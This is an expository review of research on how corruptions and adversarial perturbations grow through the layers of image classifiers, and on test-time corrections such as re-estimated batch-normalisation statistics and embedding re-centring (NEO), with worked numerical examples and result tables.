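Write $a_0(x) = x$ for the picture and $a_l(x) = f_l(a_{l-1}(x))$ for the activations of layer $l$, and let $\Delta_l = a_l(x') - a_l(x)$. If the layer's Lipschitz constant is $C_l$, the displacement grows by at most that factor in layer $l$, so the displacement of the embedding cannot exceed the product of all the constants times the change in the picture:

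$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le C_L\, C_{L-1} \cdots C_1 \, \|x' - x\|$$

The bound holds for every distortion, but the actual displacement is usually far smaller because a layer stretches different directions by different amounts. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the bound for the pair is 9, but together they leave every displacement unchanged. Ten such pairs also leave it unchanged, but their bound is about 3.5 billion. Nonlinear units can make the bound even looser. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, and its sum is negative for both the clean and the distorted input, it outputs zero for both and adds nothing to the displacement.

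Random noise spreads over all directions, including the many that a layer shrinks. The loss gradient depends on all the later layers, so an attack that follows it tends to find a direction that they stretch. An adversarial perturbation should therefore come closer to the bound than noise of the same size.

With clean and distorted copies of the same picture, researchers can skip the bound and measure the growth itself:

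$$g_l = \frac{\|\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_{l-1}\|}$$

The product of the factors $g_1$ to $g_L$ is exactly the distortion's total growth. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) uses a version of this ratio to study attacks.

A displacement that grows by a modest factor of 1.3 at every layer is about 190 times as long after 20 layers. If the clean activations also grow, by a factor of 1.2 per layer, they end up about 38 times as long, so the displacement grows only about 5 times relative to them. Noise that changed the picture by 2% of its length would then change the embedding by about 10%. If the clean activations grow by a factor of 1.4 per layer instead, they end up about 837 times as long, and the relative displacement falls to less than a quarter of its starting value. The same displacement can therefore be accurately reported as growing greatly, growing mildly or shrinking, depending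 on whether it is measured relative to the clean activations and how fast those grow.

The number of units causes a similar problem. In ResNet-18, the first convolution outputs 802,816 numbers for a standard-size image, while the embedding has 512. If a distortion changed all these numbers by the same amount, the Euclidean displacement would be about 40 times shorter in the embedding than after the first convolution, but the average change per unit would be the same at both layers. Relative displacement also corrects for the number of units.

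### Corruptions in a trained network

Dodge and Karam inferred from one blurred image of a cat that small early changes grow in later layers. Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a trained ResNet-18 with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which include Gaussian noise and fog. They counted a feature as robust if the ratio of its change to the pixel change stayed below a threshold, and computed the share of robust features after the first, fifth and ninth stages of the network. The share was high after the first stage and shrank with depth, most sharply under strict thresholds. All 15 corruptions produced this pattern.

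The ratio can compare layers under one corruption, but it doesn't account for the size of the clean activations. In the 20-layer example with clean growth of 1.4, fewer and fewer features would pass a fixed threshold even though the distortion was fading relative to the signal. The count is therefore good evidence that features change by larger amounts in deeper layers, under many kinds of corruption, but weaker evidence that deeper layers lose more of what they had computed.

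Yang and colleagues attribute the trend to deeper units responding to patterns across large parts of a picture, which may make them more exposed to fog or blur. They did not rule out a simple growth in scale as the cause.

They also tested a training method, Suppress and Diversify, at different depths. Within one stage, it keeps the filters whose outputs are most stable, replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies, and freezes the result while the other layers go on learning. Applied after the first stage, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8%, and eight runs with different random seeds gave between 34.2% and 37.6%. The gain was 0.3 points when the method was applied after the third stage and 0.1 after the fifth. Applied after the ninth, it lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell there, from 69.2% to 66.5%, so part of the loss probably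 comes from freezing a stage that the network needs to train. Still, extra stability helped most in the layers whose features were already the most stable.

### What training does to the shallow layers

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, follows a ResNet-18 through training. At successive points, the group computed CKA between the activations of clean pictures and those of their corrupted copies, at severities 3, 4 and 5. In the first convolution and the first stage of blocks, CKA declined as training went on, more steeply at higher severities. In deeper stages it went up and down without a clear trend. Estimates of mutual information, which is how much can be learned about the clean features from the corrupted ones, also declined in the early layers but stayed roughly level in the fourth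 stage.

The training curves are compatible with the count of robust features, though neither result confirms the other. The count places the problem in deep layers and the curves place it in shallow ones, but the count compares different layers of a finished network, whereas the curves compare a layer with its own earlier state. If CKA fell during training from 0.95 to 0.85 in a shallow layer and stayed near 0.6 in a deep one, the shallow layer would still be the more stable of the two in the finished network. Even if a finished network had lower CKA in its shallow layers than in its deep ones, that would not refute the count, because the count includes uniform scaling and any shift common to all pictures, and CKA ignores both.

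Yang and colleagues interpret the declining curves as shallow layers developing robust features early and then losing them as the network fits clean pictures more closely. But high similarity early in training might instead mean only that the layer had not learnt much yet. Filters still near their random starting values pass on the coarse layout of a picture more or less intact, and broad differences in brightness and colour can keep CKA high under noise or blur.

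The group's interventions at least partly support its account. When they froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and kept training the rest, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. When they instead reset the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through training and then updated them only slowly, accuracy rose to 43.1%. Early filters are evidently good enough for the deeper layers to build on, and they work better on corrupted images than the filters that full training would have produced. These results do not establish that the fall in CKA causes the loss of accuracy.

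The group fitted linear probes at several depths of ResNet-50 to find out where the usual remedies act. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one hidden layer to test what can be read from them. The group recorded how much accuracy each probe lost between clean and corrupted pictures. They compared an ordinary network with three that had improved training, including AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, and Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. Around layers 40 and 49, the probes on all three lost much less accuracy than those on the ordinary network. At layers 1 and 10, they lost almost the same amount as the ordinary network's probes. The improved networks evidently learn to tolerate the shift in their shallow features without reducing it.

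### Attacks and the early claim of steady growth

Research on adversarial perturbations began with the stronger claim that the perturbation of the features gradually increases as an attacked image passes through the network, until activations with no basis in the picture overwhelm the true ones (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*). The paper illustrates this with feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50. In one example, the network mistook an attacked image of a digital clock for a space heater. The clean image's map was active mainly on the clock, while the attacked image's map was also active in irrelevant regions.

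Feature maps from one depth can show that the features are noisy, but not that the noise has grown. Xie and colleagues relied on earlier papers for the claim that it grows. They also acknowledged that feature noise is difficult to quantify and to compare between networks, since changing a network or its training tends to change the size of all its features. Their remedy, blocks that smooth the feature maps, raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 under attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. This suggests that the noise does some harm, but gives little evidence about where it arises.

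Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, measured the effect of two attacks at several layers of a VGG-16 trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a limit. At each layer tested, Asadi and colleagues found an attacked digit's nearest neighbour among 200 clean images per class and checked whether it belonged to the digit's true class.

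| Layer of VGG-16 | Clean digits (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5 | 69.2 | not reported |
| 7 | 98.9 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 26.4 | 7.6 |
| 13 | 96.8 | 23.3 | 4.8 |

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten does not change which neighbour is nearest, so differences in scale between layers do not affect this result. It supports a gradual but uneven drift towards other classes. Under FGSM, the gap between clean and attacked digits was 26 points at layer 4, 54 at layer 7, 72 at layer 10 and 73 at layer 13, so almost all of it had appeared by layer 10. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one network on a very easy task, with a large, plainly visible perturbation.

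Asadi and colleagues then tried to repair single layers by matching the covariances of the attacked digit's channels to those of a similar clean image. A repair at layer 7 raised nearest-neighbour accuracy there from 44.5% to 88.5%, but accuracy then fell to 61.0% at layer 10 and 54.5% at layer 13. Later layers may have amplified whatever displacement the repair left, or they may have processed the repaired activations poorly because these didn't resemble the activations of any real digit. Either explanation is consistent with the results.

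Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, found that two distance measures showed opposite trends with depth when applied to the same activations. They trained five convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. At selected layers, they measured the Euclidean distance, normalised by the number of units, and the cosine distance between the activations for each of 1,000 pictures and its attacked copy.

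The Euclidean size of the perturbation stayed small through all the convolutional layers and then rose sharply in the final layer, which produces the logits. The cosine distance changed mainly in the convolutional layers, rising gradually in three networks and fluctuating in the other two. At the logits, it fell nearly to zero in every network except the ResNet, where it remained sizeable.

The jump in Euclidean distance from the embedding to the logits doesn't establish that the classification head is to blame, because the logits may simply be on a larger scale, which would produce a jump for any distortion. Nor does the drop in cosine distance establish that the earlier layers are to blame, since cosine distance shrinks if the logits share a large common component, which doesn't affect which class wins. Yoon and colleagues infer from the small angles that attacks on four of the networks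 mainly change the length of the logit vector. But multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest, so the logit vector of every misclassified picture must also have changed direction at least slightly.

Their more informative test used a denoiser, a separate network that removes perturbations from pictures before classification. For the strongest iterative attack, the denoiser reduced the mean squared error in the pixels from 4.2 to 1.6, but the distance at the final layer hardly shrank in three of the five networks. Accuracy recovered only partly, for example from 32% to 48% in VGG-19. The size of the change in the picture therefore poorly predicted the size of the change at the final layer, as one would expect if the direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size.

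### Growth at a few transitions

*A Few Large Shifts* replaces the idea of steady growth with one of sudden jumps. Yun and colleagues average the squared displacement over the $D_k$ units of stage $k$ and divide each stage's value by that of the stage before it:

$$d_k = \frac{\|\Delta_k\|^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The series runs from the picture, $k = 0$, to the logits. Growth counts as unusual when the ratio exceeds a limit set for that transition. The limit is the mean plus three standard deviations of the same ratios for pictures with harmless changes, namely a random crop, a horizontal flip or random noise.

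The experiments covered four networks on three datasets, with FGSM, PGD and two stronger attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack works directly on the margin, and AutoAttack combines several methods. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios.

| Dataset | Network | Attacked pictures over the limit (%) | Largest ratio's share of the sum (%) | Most frequent place of the largest ratio |
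|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 89.9 | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.8 | 75.8 | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 95.8 | 67.0 | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 96.8 | 62.7 | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 83.5 | 59.8 | Third to fourth stage |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 84.1 | 50.8 | Third to fourth stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 82.3 | 79.6 | Fourth to fifth stage |
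| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 83.9 | 77.6 | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 75.7 | Third to fourth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 86.2 | 71.4 | Third to fourth stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 84.1 | 53.2 | Picture to first stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 81.6 | 78.4 | Picture to first stage |

The layer where the distortion jumps most depends on both the dataset and the network, so there is no single weak layer to repair. In the same type of network, the largest jump is at the logits on CIFAR-10 and in the last convolutional stage on CIFAR-100. In the VGG networks on ImageNet, it is at the very front.

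The share of pictures over the limit also varied by attack, from 99.9% for PGD and 93.9% for FGSM to 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for Carlini–Wagner. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pictures from the last two, which are the stronger attacks, showed no unusual growth at any transition. Yun and colleagues call the idea an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

The largest ratio's share of the sum overstates how concentrated the growth is. The ratios multiply from layer to layer, so adding them gives too much weight to the largest and almost none to transitions that shrink the displacement. Suppose that of eight transitions, one has a ratio of 10, one has a ratio of 0.1 and six have a ratio of 1. The product is 1, so the average squared change per unit ends where it began, yet the largest ratio makes up 62% of the sum, which suggests one decisive jump. Adding the logarithms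 of the ratios would have avoided this problem.

### Transformers and the first layers

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and updates the tokens over a series of blocks. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the head uses it to predict the class. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, which carries earlier information forward.

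*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compares clean and attacked versions of 500 ImageNet pictures by measuring the cosine similarity of their tokens in ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer. The clean and attacked class tokens barely differed in layers 0 to 2, then diverged gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked token came to resemble that of a picture from another class. The patch tokens diverged in a similar pattern.

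The sharp change at the end is partly built into the experiment. The attack works by making the final class token match that of a chosen target picture, so late layers have to end up close to the target. The slow start is more informative, because nothing in the attack's objective requires the early layers to stay similar. (The attack also has to keep the picture itself nearly unchanged, which does limit how far the very first layers can move.)

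Islam and colleagues also found that similarity stayed higher after the residual additions than in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They suggest that residual connections preserve some of the original information. Vector addition could account for much of the difference. If a token carries forward an unchanged component of length 10, and a block adds a component of length 1 that the attack turns by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity of the block's output falls to 0, but that of the sum is still 0.99.

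For each picture, Islam and colleagues ranked units by activation times gradient and measured what share of the top 2% were important only in the attacked version. This share varied less regularly from layer to layer than the similarities did. It was low in the first layers and reached 60–70% in the later ones, then dropped sharply in the final layer or two, where the class token had moved furthest.

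In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the first layers of CLIP matter most for defence, even if an attack barely shows in them. CLIP classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. The researchers used a standard CLIP and two robust versions, FARE and TeCoA, which had further training on attacked pictures. Working from the front, they replaced the standard model's parts one after another with the corresponding parts of a robust version, and ran AutoAttack on each hybrid.

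On Caltech256, a set of pictures of everyday objects, standard CLIP classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. Replacing only its first layer, which turns image patches into tokens, with FARE's raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little more.

Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to two changes. The robust first layer passes on coarse shapes and weakens fine detail, where perturbations are mostly found. The first attention part then responds almost the same way to any picture. Its outputs for a blank white image and for 500 random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. Because this part hardly reacts to the picture, it also hardly reacts to a perturbation, but it contributes less information. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean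 pictures fell as the robust early parts were inserted.

The growth example helps reconcile this with the transformer results. If later layers multiply a displacement by 190, cutting it to a tenth in the first layer also cuts it to a tenth at the end, provided the growth factors stay the same. So the layer where the displacement is largest need not be the best place to reduce it.

Nie and colleagues always replaced parts starting from the front, so their experiment shows that robust early layers are nearly sufficient but does not test what robust deep layers could achieve alone. They also used CKA to compare standard CLIP with its robust versions, not to measure displacement under attack. The low similarity they found in the first block therefore means that further training changed what the block computes.

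### Telling attacks and corruptions apart by depth

One way to test these findings is to check whether they would still hold if one layer were rescaled without changing any of the classifier's answers. A finding that would not hold reflects the units of measurement at least as much as the distortion.

| Finding | Measure | Affected by rescaling a layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions leave fewer stable features in deep layers | Feature change over pixel change | Yes |
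| Shallow features become less stable during training | CKA | No |
| Attacked digits drift towards other classes | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | No |
| Attacks have their largest effect at the logits | Euclidean distance per unit | Yes |
| Attacks on a transformer diverge late | Cosine similarity | No, but moving the origin affects it |
| Attacks exceed the growth limit | Growth ratio against the harmless limit | No |
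| One transition dominates the growth | Share of summed ratios | Yes |

The limit in *A Few Large Shifts* still holds when a stage's activations are rescaled, because it applies to one transition at a time. Multiplying the activations by ten makes the ratio leading into that stage 100 times as large, but the limit for that transition rises by the same factor. Rescaling can, however, change the share of the sum and the location of the largest ratio.

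Measures that don't depend on a layer's scale support the finding that attacked features drift towards other classes, in both a convolutional network and a transformer. A successful attack must produce this drift by the last layer, but that requirement doesn't determine how early the drift begins. It was well under way by layer 7 of 16 in the digits and by the middle layers in the transformer. For corruptions, the evidence that the distortion grows with depth is mainly the count of robust features, which rescaling can change. Dividing by the size of each clean feature before counting would settle much of the question.

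Only Yun and colleagues measure attacks and harmless changes on the same scale, and the comparison is slightly uneven because the attacks start out smaller. Their attacks change no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range, while a flip can change one by the entire range. The larger displacement from a flip has less room to grow, so low growth ratios for flips and crops may reflect their size in pixels as much as their harmlessness.

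Detection also depends heavily on which harmless distortions are used to set the threshold. One analysis combined the largest growth ratio with a measure of output instability and flagged pictures whose combined score was unusual. With a threshold based on crops, flips and noise together, the score flagged about 5% of each type of harmless distortion and 88% of attacked pictures. With a threshold based on noise alone, it flagged 66% of crops and 80% of attacked pictures.

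Strong corruptions can also push a picture past a detector's threshold. Yun and colleagues built a detector that needs no clean copy of the picture. It reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from the embedding and combines the reconstruction errors with the instability of the output. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean pictures, it flagged about 5% of pictures with changed brightness or contrast, 6% of blurred ones, 35% of those with Gaussian noise, and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on pictures with the same corruption brought the false alarms back to about 5%.

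An attacker can also target the detector. When Yun and colleagues added the detector's score to the attack's objective, the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection at the same threshold for 77% to 79% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. The two aims did conflict, since for nearly all of 1,000 attacked pictures, the direction that increased the classification error pointed away from the one that lowered the reconstruction score. Attacks that are not designed to avoid large shifts between layers therefore often cause them, but an attacker can often suppress these shifts.

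## The shift that all inputs share, and what correcting it recovers

A growth factor describes one picture and its distorted copy. When the same fog or noise covers every picture, the displacements also share a component, their average. This single vector could be subtracted from every embedding before classification. Several methods of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to unlabelled test inputs while it is in use, do roughly this. The accuracy they restore suggests how much of the damage comes from the shared shift rather than from changes specific to a class or picture.

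### Splitting a displacement into three parts

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, write the distorted embedding of a picture from class $c$ as the clean embedding plus three terms:

$$h(x') = h(x) + \Delta_G + \Delta_c + \delta$$

Let $\mu_G$ be the global centroid, the mean of all clean embeddings, and $\mu_c$ the centroid of class $c$. A prime marks the same quantity after distortion. Then

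$$\Delta_G = \mu'_G - \mu_G, \qquad \Delta_c = \mu'_c - \mu_c - \Delta_G$$

The global shift $\Delta_G$ is the same for every picture, and the class shift $\Delta_c$ is the same for every picture in a class. The residual $\delta$ absorbs whatever these two leave over, so the equation holds for any distortion and is not a finding in itself. What matters is the relative size of the terms. With equally many pictures in each class, the class shifts average to zero over the classes and the residuals average to zero within each class. The mean squared displacement therefore splits exactly:

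$$\overline{\|h(x') - h(x)\|^2} = \|\Delta_G\|^2 + \overline{\|\Delta_c\|^2} + \overline{\|\delta\|^2}$$

In the four-point example, the sideways shift is entirely global (16 = 16 + 0 + 0), the reflection is entirely a class shift (36 = 0 + 36 + 0), and the shrinkage is part class shift and part residual (2.5 = 0 + 2.25 + 0.25). Subtracting the global shift raises accuracy from 50% to 100% after the sideways shift but leaves it at 0% after the reflection.

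Murphy and colleagues measured the effect of removing each part for ViT-Base, a vision transformer with a 768-dimensional embedding, using 50,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 5.

| Subtracted from the noisy embedding | Mean cosine with the clean embedding | Mean difference in length from the clean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.44 | 4.33 |
| Global shift | 0.51 | 3.65 |
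| Global shift and class shift | 0.64 | 5.47 |
| Mean of all noisy embeddings | 0.49 | 3.64 |

Removing the global shift accounts for most of the improvement in cosine similarity. Removing the class shift as well brings the noisy and clean embeddings a little closer in direction but makes their lengths less similar, which surprised Murphy and colleagues. After both subtractions, each corrected embedding equals the clean class centroid plus the noisy image's deviation from the noisy class centroid, and that sum need not be as long as the clean embedding.

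The change in cosine does not predict the gain in accuracy well. The noisy embeddings point away from the clean ones, with an average cosine of −0.44, yet the same network classified 57.0% of noisy pictures correctly. Subtracting the mean of the noisy embeddings raised this only to 57.7%. The shared vector may lie mostly in directions that barely affect the margins. If so, removing it restores the direction of the embeddings but changes few classifications.

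Murphy and colleagues also identified the dimension that changed most in each picture's embedding. Under reduced contrast, it was one of fewer than 20 of the 768 dimensions in 95% of pictures. Under every corruption, it was one of fewer than 50 in 80% of pictures. This concentration suggests a shared shift but does not prove one, since a dimension with unusually large activations could change the most in every picture even if it rose in some and fell in others. The jump in cosine is stronger evidence, because subtracting one vector from all the embeddings would not help so much unless many of them had moved in a similar direction.

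### Why stored statistics go stale

Batch normalisation, a component of most convolutional networks, gives a shared shift a way to do harm in every part of the network. It rescales each channel's activations $z$ with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learnt scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

$$\hat z = \gamma\, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of pictures and keeps a running average of both. In use, it applies the stored averages, so its output for one picture does not depend on the rest of the batch. But these averages come from clean training pictures, so if fog changes a channel's mean and spread, normalisation no longer brings the activations into the range that the later layers received during training.

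Suppose a channel's clean activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a later unit responds when the normalised value exceeds 1 (taking $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$). About 16% of clean activations exceed this threshold. A distortion moves the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 2. The stored statistics are still 0 and 1, so normalising with them changes nothing, and 46% of activations exceed the threshold. If the network re-estimates the statistics from distorted pictures, it subtracts 0.8 and divides by 2, and the share returns to 16%.

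Correcting the statistics restores a channel's distribution, but not necessarily its response to a particular picture. Whether the same pictures make up that 16% depends on how the distortion widened the spread. If it doubled every activation and added 0.8, re-estimation restores each one exactly. If it instead added 0.8 and independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1.73, the distorted mean and spread are the same as in the first case, but only about 39% of the activations that originally exceeded 1 still do so after re-estimation.

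### The test on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues tested this correction on ImageNet-C in 2020. They split the pictures into groups of $n$ that shared a corruption and severity, re-estimated every batch-normalisation layer's statistics on each group, and left all the weights alone. For small groups, they blended the new statistics with the stored ones, treating the latter as if they came from $N$ extra pictures:

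$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

The variance follows the same formula. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the new pictures get a third of the weight, so the mean in the example above would move from 0 to 0.27 instead of to 0.8.

Adapting a ResNet-50 with all 50,000 pictures of each condition lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting with a single picture lowered the corruption error to 71.4%, and with eight pictures it fell to 65.0%. Without the blending, the network needed about eight pictures to match its unadapted performance. Schneider and colleagues tried 25 architectures, and all of them improved, typically by about 10 points.

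The correction also helped networks trained for robustness. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error to 65.3% alone and to 51.0% with new statistics. This fits the linear-probe results of Yang and colleagues, because if AugMix leaves the shift in the shallow layers, new statistics can still correct it.

Schneider and colleagues computed the 2-Wasserstein distance between clean and corrupted statistics in each layer. They treated the channels as independent and divided by the clean standard deviation. For the single channel above, the squared distance is $0.8^2 + (2 - 1)^2 = 1.64$. In ResNet-50, the distances were largest in layers near the beginning and end of the network that reduce the resolution of the feature maps. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the early shift reflects superficial changes such as brightness, and the late one more abstract changes. Rescaling a layer would not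 change the distance, because it is measured in units of the clean standard deviation. The result therefore casts some doubt on steady growth with depth, at least for the mean and spread of each channel.

The benefit of correction depended on the network's training data. Correction lowered the error rate of a large ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%, but for the same architecture first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the rate fell only from 51.7% to 51.6%. For an even larger version, it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Schneider and colleagues infer that very large training sets can remove the shift in mean and variance. However, a network that still has the shift but has learnt to tolerate it could also produce these error rates.

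Networks are vulnerable to distorted inputs even without batch normalisation. Two versions of ResNet-50 without it had corruption errors of about 72%, slightly lower than the unadapted network's and much higher than the adapted one's. Schneider and colleagues argue that these networks have the shift too, but no stored statistics through which to correct it.

The method also helped little with other changes in the data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool ResNet-50, the error stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) similarly reports that normalisation works best against shifts in local image statistics, such as those from noise and blur, and helps less with more abstract changes.

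In Schneider and colleagues' results, ResNet-50's accuracy falls 36.9 points from 76.1% when pictures are corrupted, and the new statistics recover 11.5 of those points, or about 31%. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that differences in mean and variance mostly explain the loss. The recovery does show that, for many misclassified pictures, the features the network relies on had survived the corruption.

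### NEO and the argument from neural collapse

Most vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so they need another correction. NEO acts only on the embedding. For each new batch of pictures, it does the following:

1. Compute the embeddings and their average.
2. Add that average to a running mean of all the embeddings so far, with equal weight for every batch.
3. Subtract the running mean from each embedding and pass the result to the classification head.

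The method needs no labels, gradients or changes to the weights. When images arrive one at a time, the prediction for the first is meaningless, because the estimate is just that image's own embedding, and subtracting it leaves zero, so the logits equal the biases. The estimate becomes useful for later images.

The global shift is the difference between the mean distorted embedding and the mean clean one, but NEO subtracts the whole distorted mean. Murphy and colleagues justify this with neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Under complete collapse, all embeddings of a class are identical, the class centroids are equally far apart, and each class's weight vector points from the global centroid towards its class centroid. The head then picks the class with the nearest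 centroid.

Further theory places the global centroid at the origin and sets the biases to zero, provided that the network trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, that every class was equally common, and that training could choose the embeddings freely, as if no image or earlier layer constrained them. In that case, the clean mean drops out:

$$\Delta_G = \mu'_G - \mu_G = \mu'_G - 0 = \mu'_G$$

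Real networks only partly meet these conditions. Murphy and colleagues measured within-class variation, which would be 0 under complete collapse, at 0.61, 0.51 and 0.46 for small, base and large vision transformers. Overall, they found ViT-Base the closest to collapse, but it consistently gained less from NEO than the other two across their datasets. In this small sample of three networks, more collapse did not go with a better correction. The cosine table gives more direct support for ViT-Base, since subtracting the whole mean worked almost as well as subtracting the true global shift (0.49 against 0.51).

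Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, object that the origin need not be the centre of the data. If the last operation before the head replaces negative values with zero, as in a ResNet, no embedding has a negative coordinate, so the origin sits at a corner of the occupied region. The four-point example shows the danger. Add (100, 0) to every embedding and set the biases to −50 for class A and +50 for class B, so that all the answers stay the same. Subtracting the mean then removes the 100 but leaves the biases, and the head assigns every input to class B, even without any distortion. (For networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, Murphy and colleagues also reset the biases to equal values, which would prevent this.)

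### How much accuracy NEO restores

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base from 55.6% to 59.2%. In their abstract, Murphy and colleagues say this took a single batch of 64 pictures, but their results table gives the same figures for 512 pictures per corruption. The discrepancy probably matters little, because accuracy rose only marginally beyond 64 pictures in their test of sample size. Using just one picture raised accuracy on the others by 1.5 points.

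Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) provide an independent check in *Tempora*, using a ResNet-50 and nearly all the ImageNet-C pictures at severity 5. The table combines their accuracies with those of Murphy and colleagues for ViT-Base. The last column gives the accuracy when batch normalisation uses statistics from the corrupted pictures.

| Corruption | ViT-Base, unadapted (%) | ViT-Base, NEO (%) | ResNet-50, unadapted (%) | ResNet-50, NEO (%) | ResNet-50, new statistics (%) |
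|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 57.0 | 57.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 46.9 | 49.8 | 17.9 | 21.1 | 15.1 |
| Zoom blur | 44.8 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 38.9 |
| Fog | 65.8 | 71.2 | 24.0 | 30.6 | 47.8 |
| Brightness | 77.9 | 78.3 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 32.6 | 58.2 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 16.9 |
| Elastic stretching | 45.8 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 24.9 | 44.2 |
| JPEG compression | 67.9 | 69.1 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
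| Mean of all 15 | 55.6 | 59.2 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 31.7 |

NEO improved both networks under all 15 corruptions, so the gain does not depend on a transformer or on a clean centroid at the origin. Reduced contrast accounts for almost half of ViT-Base's average gain of 3.6 points, and the mean gain over the other 14 corruptions is 2.0 points. Contrast was also the corruption that concentrated the largest changes in fewer than 20 dimensions. On ResNet-50, NEO gained only 2.7 points under contrast, so the size of the shared shift's effect depends on the network as well as the distortion.

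New batch-normalisation statistics recovered far more of ResNet-50's accuracy than NEO did. They correct each channel's spread as well as its mean, and they do this throughout the network. Where the correction is made matters because a shift that all pictures share in one layer may not be shared in the next. Suppose a distortion adds 0.8 to a unit's sum, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. The distortion then raises the unit's output by 0.8 for a picture with a clean sum of 1, but the output stays at zero for a picture with a clean sum of −2. Subtracting 0.8 before the nonlinear step corrects both outputs, but subtracting the same amount from both afterwards cannot, whatever the amount.

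Sreeram and colleagues found that the new statistics lowered accuracy under only one of the corruptions they tested, defocus blur. Murphy and colleagues, using another ResNet-50 and only 512 pictures per corruption, found losses for defocus blur, JPEG compression and all three kinds of noise. Much of the disagreement comes from how accurate the networks were before adaptation. Under Gaussian noise, adaptation brought the two networks to similar accuracies, raising Sreeram's from 3.0% to 16.2% but lowering Murphy's, which already tolerated noise fairly well, from 21.0% to 13.9%.

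### When the inputs do not share one shift

All these corrections estimate a shift by averaging, so they work only if the pictures they correct shift by roughly that average. If half the inputs in the four-point example move by (4, 0) and the other half by (−4, 0), the mean shift is zero. Re-centring then does nothing, and accuracy stays at 50%.

Schneider and colleagues tested a similar case by shuffling all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. New statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, whereas they lowered it by more than 11 points when each group had a single corruption. *MixTTA* (2026) also combines several types of corruption within one batch. It reports only a marginal gain from a method that aligns the features' correlations with a fixed target, and a larger gain from its own correction, which mixes channels according to the current features.

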